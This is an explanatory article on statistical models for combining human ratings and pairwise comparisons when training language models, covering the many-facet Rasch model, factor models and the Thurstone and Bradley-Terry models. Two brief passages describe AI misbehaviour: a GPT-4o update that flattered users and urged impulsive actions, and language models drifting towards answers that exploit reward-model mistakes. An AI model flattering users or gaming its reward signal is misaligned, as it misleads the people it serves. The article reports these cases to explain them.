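# Latent trait models and pairwise choice models for aggregating human feedback

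## How ratings and comparisons become scores

Latent trait models and pairwise choice models are statistical models that turn many human judgements into scores. A latent trait model uses ratings that people give to each piece of work on a fixed scale, and it estimates both the quality of the work and the raters' habits. Educational testers have long used such models for essays and spoken answers. A pairwise choice model uses comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of work, and it finds the scores that best explain those choices. AI developers now collect both kinds of judgement, mainly to train language models to give answers that people find good.

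### Why developers collect human judgements

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but its answers can still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Training it further requires a number that rises as answers improve, and nobody knows how to write a formula for most of what people want from an answer. A 2026 talk, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, uses the example of a backflip. Most viewers can pick the better of two, but hardly any could define a good one precisely enough for a computer to optimise. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recognising a good answer is also far easier than writing one. So developers ask people to judge what the model has written.

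The standard way of using these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the language model to imitate them.
2. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, people judge them, and the developer uses the judgements to train a reward model.
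3. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The algorithm in step 3 also subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the version produced in step 1. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits the approach to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained Atari-playing and robotic agents from human comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to large language models in 2022 with InstructGPT.

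A reward model is a neural network, trained on human judgements, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Developers often make one by replacing the final layer of a language model, which predicts words, with a small layer that outputs a score. For each pair of answers that people have compared, training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the score of the rejected one. Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so developers use the reward model to estimate how people would have judged them.

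The language model then trains against that guess, so a fault in the scores can become a fault in the product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI tentatively attributed part of the problem to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that the update's several changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

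Training has since moved beyond the three steps. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a single pipeline in 2022 and 2023, and recipes by 2026 in which developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. Some methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often verify whether an answer is correct, which Lambert notes makes the reward model optional.

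Developers still use judgements of which answer is better to build the newest AI systems. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of such data comes from people and how much from other AI models.

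### Two ways to ask

A rating is a judgement of one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, and a comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs is better. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes an OpenAI summarisation project that used both. People compared pairs of summaries to provide training data for the reward model. Separately, fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, to find out which of the resulting systems wrote the best summaries.

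The form that people fill in can make it hard to tell a rating from a comparison. Lambert gives the example of a five-point form that goes from a strong preference for answer A, through a tie, to a strong preference for answer B. The worker enters a number from 1 to 5, as for a rating, but the number describes a pair. In early work, researchers at Anthropic offered eight levels and no tie, then trained the reward model using only which answer won each pair. A thumbs-up button also collects ratings, with only two categories.

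Ratings are easy to convert into comparisons. For the UltraFeedback dataset and its successors, researchers paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Comparisons cannot be converted back into ratings, because a person who prefers one answer to another may think both are excellent or both are wrong, and the recorded choice is the same in either case. Most developers nevertheless train on comparisons, and those who also collect ratings often keep them as supplementary information.

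Whether the feedback is ratings or comparisons, the developer has judgements from many people and needs one score per output. Averaging is the usual way to combine ratings when raters disagree, and it relies on an implicit model. It treats a 5 from one person as equal to a 5 from another, and the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 5 to 6.

Counting wins has a similar weakness for comparisons, because an output compared only with weak outputs will look better than an equally good one compared with strong outputs. Statistical models make such assumptions explicit, so people can check and change them. For ratings, the leading candidate is the many-facet Rasch model, which includes a term for how harsh each rater is. For comparisons, it is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two outputs' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

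In both models, the score estimates a latent quantity, which researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from people's responses. For example, they might infer a summary's coherence from ratings, such as a 6 from one person and a 4 from another, or from comparisons, such as seven out of ten people preferring that summary to another.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

The step from judgements to a latent quantity runs through a little arithmetic that the two models share. Suppose that people who compare two summaries prefer the first one three times out of four. The probability that a person prefers it is 0.75. The odds are that probability divided by the probability of the opposite, 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, or three to one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3, which is about 1.10. The logistic function goes the other way, from log-odds z back to a probability:

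σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function returns 0.75 when z = 1.10, so in the Bradley-Terry model, a summary that scores 1.10 higher than another should win three comparisons in four. If their scores are equal, each has a 0.5 probability of winning.

Log-odds are convenient because they have no upper or lower limit, so one can add and subtract them freely. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so an improvement cannot always add 0.25. A summary that already wins 90% of the time can gain at most 0.10. If the better summary's log-odds rise by another 1.10, its odds triple again, from 3 to 9, and its probability of winning rises from 0.75 to 0.90. A third improvement of the same size raises the odds to 27 and the probability to about 0.96.

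A seven-point scale has more than two possible answers, so the many-facet Rasch model uses the log-odds between neighbouring categories, such as the log-odds that a rater gives a 6 rather than a 5. These log-odds rise with the quality of the output and fall with the harshness of the rater.

### How raters differ

Psychometricians, who study measurement in psychology and education, have names for the ways raters differ. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually clear examples from AI safety testing. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 language model responses to invented mental health messages on eight criteria, using a five-point scale. They had first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples.

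Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower ratings than other raters give to outputs of the same quality. Among psychiatrists who rated the same 360 responses, the most lenient gave an average rating of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64.

Scale use is how a rater spreads judgements over the categories, apart from severity. A rater who gives only 3s, 4s and 5s on a scale from 1 to 7 shows what psychometricians call centrality, and makes good and bad outputs look more alike than they are. One of the psychiatrists used even less of the scale on the criterion for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. In an interview, the psychiatrist said that a response had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI to get a high mark, and few did. The 2s therefore reflect a standard, perhaps a reasonable one, as well as scale use.

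The halo effect is the tendency to let an overall impression influence the ratings on separate criteria. The psychiatrists' ratings of how severe a potential harm was and how likely it was were closely correlated (0.914, where 1 is perfect), and Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters went by an overall sense of risk. A high correlation alone does not establish a halo effect, since the responses that could do the gravest harm may also be the most likely to do it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) therefore counts as halo only the correlation that remains after a statistical model has accounted for the real quality of the work.

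Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's judgements of the same outputs match. One common measure is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs. For the psychiatrists, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across criteria, and by a widely used rule of thumb anything below 0.40 is poor. With all criteria pooled it was 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from the raters and from error. Three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general would differ, but their ratings show that expertise and shared instructions do not guarantee agreement.

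Some measures of agreement, such as correlation, don't detect differences in severity. If one rater, human or machine, scores every item exactly one point lower than another, their scores still correlate perfectly. Sunkavalli found a similar pattern when twelve language models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' marks all correlated about equally well with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart.

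How much rater effects matter depends partly on who the raters are. Large testing companies employ big pools of trained raters, many of them career raters, and some research has found few large rater effects among them. AI developers often hire crowd workers, or specialists for temporary projects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that these pools may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters could noticeably affect the results.

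### Two raters and three responses

Suppose two people, Lee and Hana, rate responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. Lee rates responses A and B, and Hana rates responses B and C.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 5 | 6 | – |
| Hana | – | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Lee rated B one point above A, and Hana rated C one point above B, yet all three responses have the same mean rating. A developer who trained a reward model on these means would teach it to score the responses equally.

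Response B is the only one that both Lee and Hana rated, and Hana scored it two points lower. Hana may be harsher about everything or avoid the top of the scale. One of them may have been tired and would give a different number tomorrow. Or Lee may like B for its warmth while Hana marks it down for a factual error, in which case neither has made a mistake. Four numbers are too few to distinguish these explanations, and each calls for a different treatment.

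How well a method handles data like these depends on the answers to six questions. Can it separate Hana's severity from the quality of the responses she happened to read? Can it handle some raters spreading their ratings widely while others keep to the middle of the scale? Are comparisons more reliable than ratings, meaning that Lee and Hana would agree more often with each other, and with themselves a week later? If a response can be warm and wrong at once, should people give it one overall judgement or a separate one for each quality, and how should the developer combine the results? Does a reward model trained on one kind of judgement predict people's preferences better, and lead to a better language model, than one trained on the other? And if Lee and Hana really do want different things, is there a single score to find?

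## The case for rating responses and modelling the raters

Unlike a comparison, a rating records how good a response is by itself. Critics usually object that one person may give a 6 to a response that another would give a 4. Supporters reply that such differences follow a pattern, which a statistical model can estimate and remove from the scores.

The three psychiatrists had practised together and still disagreed, so training raters, the obvious alternative to modelling them, may not make them agree. The psychometrician John Linacre, who published the many-facet Rasch model in 1989, does not see such disagreement as a defect. In Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, he describes the rater as an independent expert rather than a "scoring machine". *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* defines severity as the standards that a judge imposes,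 and describes differences between judges as expected because each has a different view of the task and the profession. Hana can therefore be harsher than Lee and just as good a judge, provided that she is consistently harsh.

### Correcting Hana's ratings

The simplest model of this kind has one number for each response and one for each rater:

rating = quality − severity + error

If we set Lee's severity to 0, quality is on Lee's scale, so Lee's ratings give A a quality of 5 and B a quality of 6. Hana gave B a 4, so her severity is 6 − 4 = 2. She gave C a 5, so C's quality is 5 + 2 = 7. The three responses that all had a mean rating of 5 now score 5, 6 and 7.

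Setting Lee's severity to 0 is only a convention. If we set Hana's to 0 instead, the scores would be 3, 4 and 5, and the gaps between responses would be the same.

The model has four unknowns here (three qualities and Hana's severity) and only four ratings, so it fits perfectly and no data are left to check it. If Hana gave B a 4 because of a factual error that Lee missed, the model would still make the same correction to C, and the correction would be wrong. More responses rated by both Hana and Lee would show whether a single severity fits Hana. It would be believable if she rated each of ten responses about two points lower than Lee did, but not if the gap ranged from zero to four.

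Now suppose that Hana never rated B. The remaining ratings are Lee's 5 for A and 6 for B, and Hana's 5 for C. C is the best response if Hana is two points harsher than Lee, ties with A if they are equally harsh, and is the worst of the three if Hana is a point more lenient. All three possibilities fit the ratings perfectly. Another thousand ratings from each person would not help if they still had no responses in common, unless we could assume that their batches were equally good. That is a fair assumption when the batches are large and randomly assigned.

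Psychometricians call this overlap linkage. It can be indirect. Lee and Hana need not rate any of the same responses if each shares some with a third rater. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, require a network of ratings that connects every rater, criterion and piece of work to every other. They warn against having one judge mark everybody's first task and another mark everybody's second, which breaks the network. If marks on the second task are lower, either the task was harder or the judge was harsher, and the data are not enough to tell which. Rotating the judges among the tasks solves the problem.

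*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) uses 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews to show why linkage is useful to a company. One reviewer scored recordings from every fortnightly batch between March and August 2026. A harsher reviewer joined in May and scored about half of each batch after that. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's. The raw average stayed flat because these lower scores cancelled out the agent's improvement, which was about 0.1 standard deviations a month after correcting for the difference between reviewers. If the second reviewer had replaced the first instead of working alongside them, the company would have seen a sudden drop in scores and had no way to explain it.

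### Factor models for continuous ratings

Subtracting a severity corrects for raters who are harsh, but not for raters who stretch or squeeze the scale. A factor model deals with both. For ratings that one can treat as continuous, such as marks out of 100, its simplest form is:

rating = intercept + loading × quality + error

Each rater has an intercept and a loading. Severe raters have low intercepts. The loading is how many points a rater's judgement moves when quality rises by one unit, so a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale has a small loading. If every loading is 1, the factor model becomes the additive model that gave the scores of 5, 6 and 7.

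Loadings can change the answer considerably. If Lee's loading is 1 and Hana's is 0.5, Hana's one-point gap between B and C represents two units of quality, and C scores 8 on Lee's scale instead of 7. Four ratings are too few to estimate Hana's loading. Estimating it requires many responses that several people have rated, because the model infers the loadings from how strongly the raters' judgements rise and fall together. It can then give more weight to people whose ratings follow quality closely than to people whose ratings are mostly noise.

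A factor model works equally well with criteria in place of raters, and with several latent quantities instead of one. Anderlucci, Lubisco and Mignani, who analysed judges' marks in *Investigating the judges' performance in a national competition of sport dance*, find factor analysis more flexible for studying how variables relate to one another, but note that researchers generally prefer the Rasch approach when they want a single scale that summarises all the items.

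Another, simpler reason to go beyond the factor model is that it can predict ratings outside the scale, such as an 8 for Lee. If it puts Hana two points below Lee, it predicts that she will give a 0 to a response that Lee rated 2, but her form has no 0. Log-odds have no minimum or maximum, unlike raw ratings, so psychometricians usually add and subtract on the log-odds scale.

### From test questions to rating categories

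The log-odds models come from a problem much like Hana's and Lee's. In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading had developed in 125 former pupils who had struggled with it at school. As they improved, their teachers had given them harder texts, so the same number of mistakes meant different things on different tests. The statistician Georg Rasch, who tells the story in *On Specific Objectivity* (1977), needed a way to compare readers that did not depend on which text each had read.

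For questions with right and wrong answers, Rasch's solution was:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

The log-odds of a right answer are the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose that two pupils have abilities of 2 and 1. Their log-odds are 2 and 1 on a question with difficulty 0, and −1 and −2 on a question with difficulty 3. The difference is 1 on both questions because the difficulty cancels out, so the abler pupil's odds are always e (about 2.7) times the other's.

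Rasch called this property specific objectivity. A comparison of two people does not depend on which questions they answered, and a comparison of two questions does not depend on who answered them. Without it, he wrote, comparing two people would be like finding that the relative volumes of a glass and a bottle depended on the heights of some books on a shelf. Sachdeva and Boudol, who apply the idea to AI, call it invariance. Rasch credited the insight partly to the economist Ragnar Frisch. When Rasch explained a related model of reading speed to him in 1959, Frisch kept exclaiming that the person parameter "was eliminated". It took Rasch days to see why that mattered.

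A scale with several categories needs one more ingredient, a threshold for each step up:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − threshold_k

P_k is the probability of category k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the category below. When quality equals the threshold between them, the two categories are equally likely. Suppose a scale runs from 1 to 4 with thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and a response has quality 0. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5, so a 2 is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as a 1. By the same arithmetic, a 3 is as likely as a 2 and about 4.5 times as likely as a 4. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, they are about 9%, 41%, 41% and 9%.

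Most well-known models for ordered categories are variations on this formula. In the rating scale model, each criterion has its own difficulty, but all criteria share the same threshold spacing. In the partial credit model, each criterion has its own thresholds, which makes sense if the step from 3 to 4 is small for coherence but large for accuracy. The graded response model instead uses the log-odds of a rating of k or higher against any lower rating, so its thresholds are always in ascending order, whereas those in the partial credit model may not be.

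A further extension multiplies the right-hand side by a discrimination parameter:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = discrimination × (quality − threshold_k)

Suppose a response lies one unit above the threshold between two adjacent categories. If the rater chooses one of those two, the chance of the higher one is 88% when the discrimination is 2 and 62% when it is 0.5. Discrimination corresponds to the loading in a factor model, and it can vary by criterion, rater or both.

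### Adding the rater

Rasch's model has two ingredients, people and questions. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, uses that name for the class of models with more than two. The version that matters most for human feedback adds the rater:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k

- **Quality** belongs to the response. It is what the developer wants to know.
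- **Criterion difficulty** is higher for criteria on which good ratings are harder to get. Full marks for factual accuracy might be rarer than full marks for coherence.
- **Rater severity** is higher for harsher raters.
- **The threshold** belongs to the step between two neighbouring categories. It reflects how the scale works in general, for instance that raters give out very few 7s.

All four are in log-odds units, which psychometricians call logits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish want AI developers to apply this model to human labels, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings that people and language models gave to the same kind of summaries.

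The scale from 1 to 4 shows how this differs from subtracting points. Suppose one rater is one logit harsher than another. For a response of quality 1, the lenient rater's expected rating is 3.1 and the harsh rater's is 2.5, a gap of 0.6 points. For an excellent response of quality 3, the expected ratings are 3.8 and 3.5, a gap less than half as large. The difference in severity is constant in logits, but its effect in points shrinks near the ends of the scale, and expected ratings never fall outside the scale.

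Logits are awkward to report, so researchers often convert them back into points on the rating scale. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), which studies essays by language learners, uses "fair average" scores. A fair average is the rating a rater of average severity would be expected to give a piece of work.

Linacre and colleagues tested the model on a certification exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen thoroughly trained judges marked 287 candidates on 15 tasks, using a scale from 0 to 3. The judges' severity ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits, so a candidate's odds of getting a 3 rather than a 2 were about 2.4 times as high with the most lenient judge as with the harshest. Two candidates had raw totals of 33 and 25, but after correction for severity their estimated abilities were practically equal, at 0.41 and 0.43 logits. A pass mark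 of 30 on the raw total would have failed only the second, who had drawn harsher judges.

However, the correction changed little across the exam as a whole, with a rank correlation of 0.976 between raw totals and corrected scores. Rotation had given most candidates a fair mixture of judges, so the model mattered mainly for the few who didn't get one. It should matter more in AI labelling, where a response often has only one or two raters and the assignment of raters may be unplanned.

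### Total scores and the Rasch school

Under the Rasch model, two people who answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, even if they got different questions right. The number of correct answers is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information in the answers about the person's ability.

Suppose a pupil answers two questions, with difficulties of 0 and 2, and gets exactly one right. The probability that it was the easy one is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. This formula does not include the pupil's ability, so a strong pupil and a weak one who each get one question right are equally likely to have got the easy one. The examiner therefore learns nothing more about a pupil's ability from knowing which question the pupil got right.

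Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, proves the converse, that if answers depend only on ability minus difficulty and the total is sufficient, the model must be Rasch's. Anyone who reports a plain total and discards the pattern of answers is therefore relying on the Rasch model, knowingly or not. The result does not justify averaging Lee's and Hana's ratings, because a total is comparable only with other totals from the same raters and criteria.

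Adding a discrimination parameter removes this property. The sufficient statistic becomes a weighted total that gives more weight to criteria or raters that discriminate better, and the weights must be estimated from the data. The same difference in quality also changes the log-odds by a different amount on each criterion, so the criteria no longer share a unit.

Users of item response theory fall into two camps here. Most statisticians choose the model that fits the data best, and add a discrimination parameter if raters differ in how sharply they distinguish between responses. Rasch's followers keep the model and question any data that don't fit it. In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* (1967), the psychometrician Benjamin Wright called objectivity the "guiding star" for models of mental measurement, a standard that a model without specific objectivity does not meet.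 Linacre says more bluntly on the Winsteps page that the latent variable "is the truth", and that data that don't accord with the model give a distorted picture of it.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply this principle to AI evaluation. They treat a poor fit as information about the criteria, the raters or the concept being measured, rather than as a reason to change the model. Their data come from a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten items. They merged answer categories where the scales did not work as the model requires, which left five of the ten items, including those on violence and genocide, with two categories each.

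Supporters of more flexible models reply, as Stanford AIMS Lab puts it, that a flexible model which fits the data is good enough for ranking and selection, and that discarding items to suit the Rasch model wastes information. This argument has some force for human feedback, because the rater whose judgements fit worst may be careless or may be the only one who checked the facts. A developer who has already paid for the ratings will want to use the information in either case. The Rasch approach is more persuasive at the design stage, when a developer can still rewrite a confusing criterion. Its scores are independent of the raters only to the extent that the data fit the model.

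### Fitting the model and checking the raters

Sufficiency makes the model easy to fit. The usual method, joint maximum likelihood, starts from rough guesses for every quality, difficulty, severity and threshold, and calculates the total each rater should have given under those guesses. If Hana's actual total is lower, the program raises its estimate of her severity. It adjusts the estimates for responses and criteria in the same way, adjusts the thresholds to match the predicted number of ratings in each category to the actual number, and repeats the cycle until expected and observed totals agree. The method uses only the ratings that exist, so missing ratings need no special treatment. A response that received only top-category ratings has to be handled separately, because its estimated quality would otherwise rise without limit.

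The fitted model also gives a standard error for each score. In the histotechnology exam, the two candidates who scored 25 under different judges each had 15 ratings and a standard error of 0.27 logits. By the usual square-root rule, a response with four such ratings would have a standard error of about 0.5 logits, about twice the standard deviation of the judges' severities (0.24). Correcting for severity removes a bias but does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few ratings.

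For each rater, the software reports a severity and a fit statistic. The fit statistic, or mean square, compares how far the rater's judgements differed from the model's predictions with how far they would be expected to differ by chance. Its expected value is 1. The highest value in the exam, 1.33, means 33% more variation than the model predicts, which could indicate carelessness or unusual standards. The lowest, 0.78, means the ratings were suspiciously predictable, as happens when a judge keeps to a couple of safe categories. Linacre and colleagues considered all fifteen judges acceptable. A separate chi-square test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the judges were all equally severe.

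NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) notes that agreement statistics cannot reveal what type of error a rater makes, which a supervisor needs to know before retraining anyone. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters who fall below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on severity, and again on centrality. This rule helps set priorities, but it flags about 5% of raters on each measure however good or bad the group is. A rater flagged only for severity may need no retraining, since the model has already corrected for severity.

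### What the model assumes

The many-facet model gives each response a single number for quality. If some responses are warm but wrong, one number cannot describe both their warmth and their correctness, and a multidimensional model would be needed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked this for the OpenAI summaries and found that a single dimension fitted the four criteria well, although four criteria are too few for a demanding test.

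The standard model also assumes that ratings are independent given the quality, difficulty, severity and thresholds. A halo effect breaks this assumption, and so does a feature of the response that affects every rater on one criterion, such as a glaring mistake. The model then treats ten ratings of that criterion as ten independent pieces of evidence about overall quality, so it understates the uncertainty in its estimate.

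Another assumption is that each rater has one severity, which applies to every criterion and never changes, but Zhang and Esposito found that severity varied by criterion. Their two reviewers differed by 1.40 standard deviations on how well the agent avoided long pauses, and by almost nothing on whether the video froze. People seem to differ most where a criterion asks for a judgement of degree. Sachdeva and Boudol added a separate severity for each combination of rater and item when nine language models rated hateful comments, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant.

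Severity can also change over time. The gap in severity between Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, more than chance would explain, though it showed no trend. Zhang and Esposito consider a constant severity good enough for following the agent over months, but not for judging a single batch. Overlap between reviewers also cannot reveal a change they share. If both had gradually become stricter together, the agent would have appeared to get worse.

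Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, relax nearly all these assumptions at once. Their model gives each rater a separate severity on each criterion, lets severity depend on the quality of the previous item rated, and lets discrimination change over a session. They applied it to data from 100 people who each smelled and rated ten odours. Discrimination rose over the session, which suggests that people got better at telling odours apart with practice.

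Allowing the model to include people's different reactions to particular odours, and differences in each odour from one criterion to another, lowered its score from 11,159 to 9,660 on a measure of predictive accuracy where lower is better. Adding the effects of order and practice improved the score by only 14. Smell is unusually personal, so the balance may differ for AI responses. If it is similar, a fixed severity for each rater misses most of what distinguishes one person's ratings from another's, and modelling drift would not capture it either.

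### What the overlap costs

All this depends on raters judging some of the same responses, which leaves fewer ratings for new ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five raters per response as an example of adequate replication. With four raters per response, 10,000 ratings cover 2,500 responses.

Linkage alone requires far fewer ratings. Zhang and Esposito recommend having two raters rate the same fraction of every batch and keeping at least one rater on all the batches. If that fraction were a tenth, 10,000 responses would need 11,000 ratings. The histotechnology exam linked its judges without any repeat ratings. Three judges each marked five of a candidate's fifteen tasks, and the combination of judges varied from one candidate to the next. A developer could copy this by having different people rate the same response on different criteria. This design relies on the criteria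 all measuring the same quality, because a coherent but inaccurate response would look like one that a lenient person had rated for coherence and a harsh person had rated for accuracy.

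## The case for asking which response is better

Rating models estimate each rater's severity and subtract it, which requires overlap between raters. Supporters of comparisons would rather ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on severity. If Hana is choosing between B and C, being a harsh judge of both doesn't affect her choice.

Supporters of pairwise comparison also believe that raters find it easier to say which response is better than to score a single response. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, give the strongest form of this argument by quoting the psychologist Donald Laming: "There is no absolute judgement." On this view, a rater who gives an essay a 5 is already comparing it with something, perhaps a mark scheme or the last few essays in the pile, and each rater uses a different comparison. Placing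 a second essay beside the first gives every rater the same one.

Judges who only have to choose the better of two responses don't need to learn a scale. Whitehouse and Pollitt asked 23 geography teachers and examiners to compare 564 school essays on river flooding. The judges received two statements of what matters in geography instead of a mark scheme, and chose the essay that showed more evidence of it. Sixteen of them attended a training day, and the other seven had a telephone briefing of about 40 minutes, mostly on how to use the software. However, almost all of them already taught at that level, so they started with a good deal of shared understanding.

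Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, relied on people without such expertise. Their contractors read one or two sentences about a task, watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two, and took three to five seconds on average to choose. But Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier than scores only "in some domains", and choosing between two long answers about tax law takes longer than choosing between short clips. Much of the later literature assumes that comparisons are easier. For example, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write that preferences are "often far easier" to express than calibrated scores.

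Comparisons can also pick up smaller differences than ratings can. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that people may distinguish between two items that they would put in the same category on a rating scale. For example, someone who would give two summaries a 6 may still think one is better.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

The statistical theory began in 1927 with *A Law of Comparative Judgment* by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always choose the same one. Thurstone supposed that each specimen's apparent quality varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a typical value. The judge picks whichever specimen seems better at the time.

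If two specimens are close in quality, their impressions overlap and the choice could go either way. If they are far apart, the better one nearly always wins. The proportion of wins therefore reveals the distance between them:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

- **S₁ and S₂** are the typical values of the two specimens, which the researcher wants to know.
- **σ₁ and σ₂** are the standard deviations of the two impressions.
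- **r** is the correlation between the two impressions when someone judges them together.
- **x₁₂** is the proportion of judgements in favour of the first specimen, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, and 75% becomes 0.67.

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. This general form has too many unknowns to solve, so Thurstone set out five cases with different simplifications. The simplest, Case V, assumes that r is zero and that every specimen has the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit:

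S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂

Under Thurstone's Case V, if three quarters of judgements favour the first specimen, the two specimens are 1.41 × 0.67 = 0.95 units apart. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

### The Bradley-Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model, which they applied to the taste of roast pork. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, acknowledges that Ernst Zermelo had proposed it in 1929 for chess players. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

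P(i beats j) = strength_i / (strength_i + strength_j)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If we define an item's score as the natural logarithm of its strength, the formula becomes the logistic function of a difference:

P(i beats j) = σ(score_i − score_j)

In both the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's Case V, the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Thurstone's model converts that difference into a probability using the normal curve, while the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, which has slightly heavier tails. Suppose we set the units so that an item one step better wins 75% of the time in both models. An item two steps better then wins 91% of the time in Thurstone's model and 90% in the Bradley-Terry model, and an item three steps better wins 98% and 96% of the time. Bradley reports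 that the two models give very similar results in practice, and prefers the logistic version because it has more extensions.

Data from Cattelan's review show how well such a model can summarise people's choices. Researchers asked 303 business students in Vienna to choose between pairs of six universities for a semester abroad. Thurstone's model reduces the results for all fifteen pairs to one score per university. The fitted scores imply that 66% of students prefer London to Paris and 84% prefer London to Stockholm. The actual figures were 66% and 86%, with undecided students split evenly.

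### Why severity drops out

Suppose that rater j sees the quality of each response minus a personal severity, as in the simplest rating model. The difference that the rater sees between C and B is:

(quality_C − severity_j) − (quality_B − severity_j)
= quality_C − quality_B

A rater's severity, whatever its size, cancels out when they compare two responses, so nobody has to estimate it. This works even if severity changes over time. If Hana becomes harsher as the afternoon goes on, she is still about equally harsh to two responses that she reads together. Comparing recordings within each batch would have spared Zhang and Esposito the problem of the shifting gap in severity between their two reviewers.

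Thurstone had noticed the same effect. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes r positive and the square root in the formula smaller. When both standard deviations are 1, the square root is 1.41 if r is 0 and 1 if r is 0.5. With a smaller square root, the same real difference in quality produces more consistent choices.

However, only the bias that affects both judgements equally cancels out. If Hana is especially harsh on long responses and C is longer than B, her extra harshness towards C remains. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) allows for this by giving each rater a separate bias for each response. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the differences between these biases behave like random logistic noise. A bias that most raters share, such as a liking for confident answers, is not random in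 this sense, so the model's quality scores will include it.

### Lee and Hana choose

Lee rated A below B, and Hana rated B below C. If they choose in line with their ratings, Lee picks B over A and Hana picks C over B. These choices give the order C, B, A without an estimate of how harsh Hana is. Correcting the ratings for severity gave the same order.

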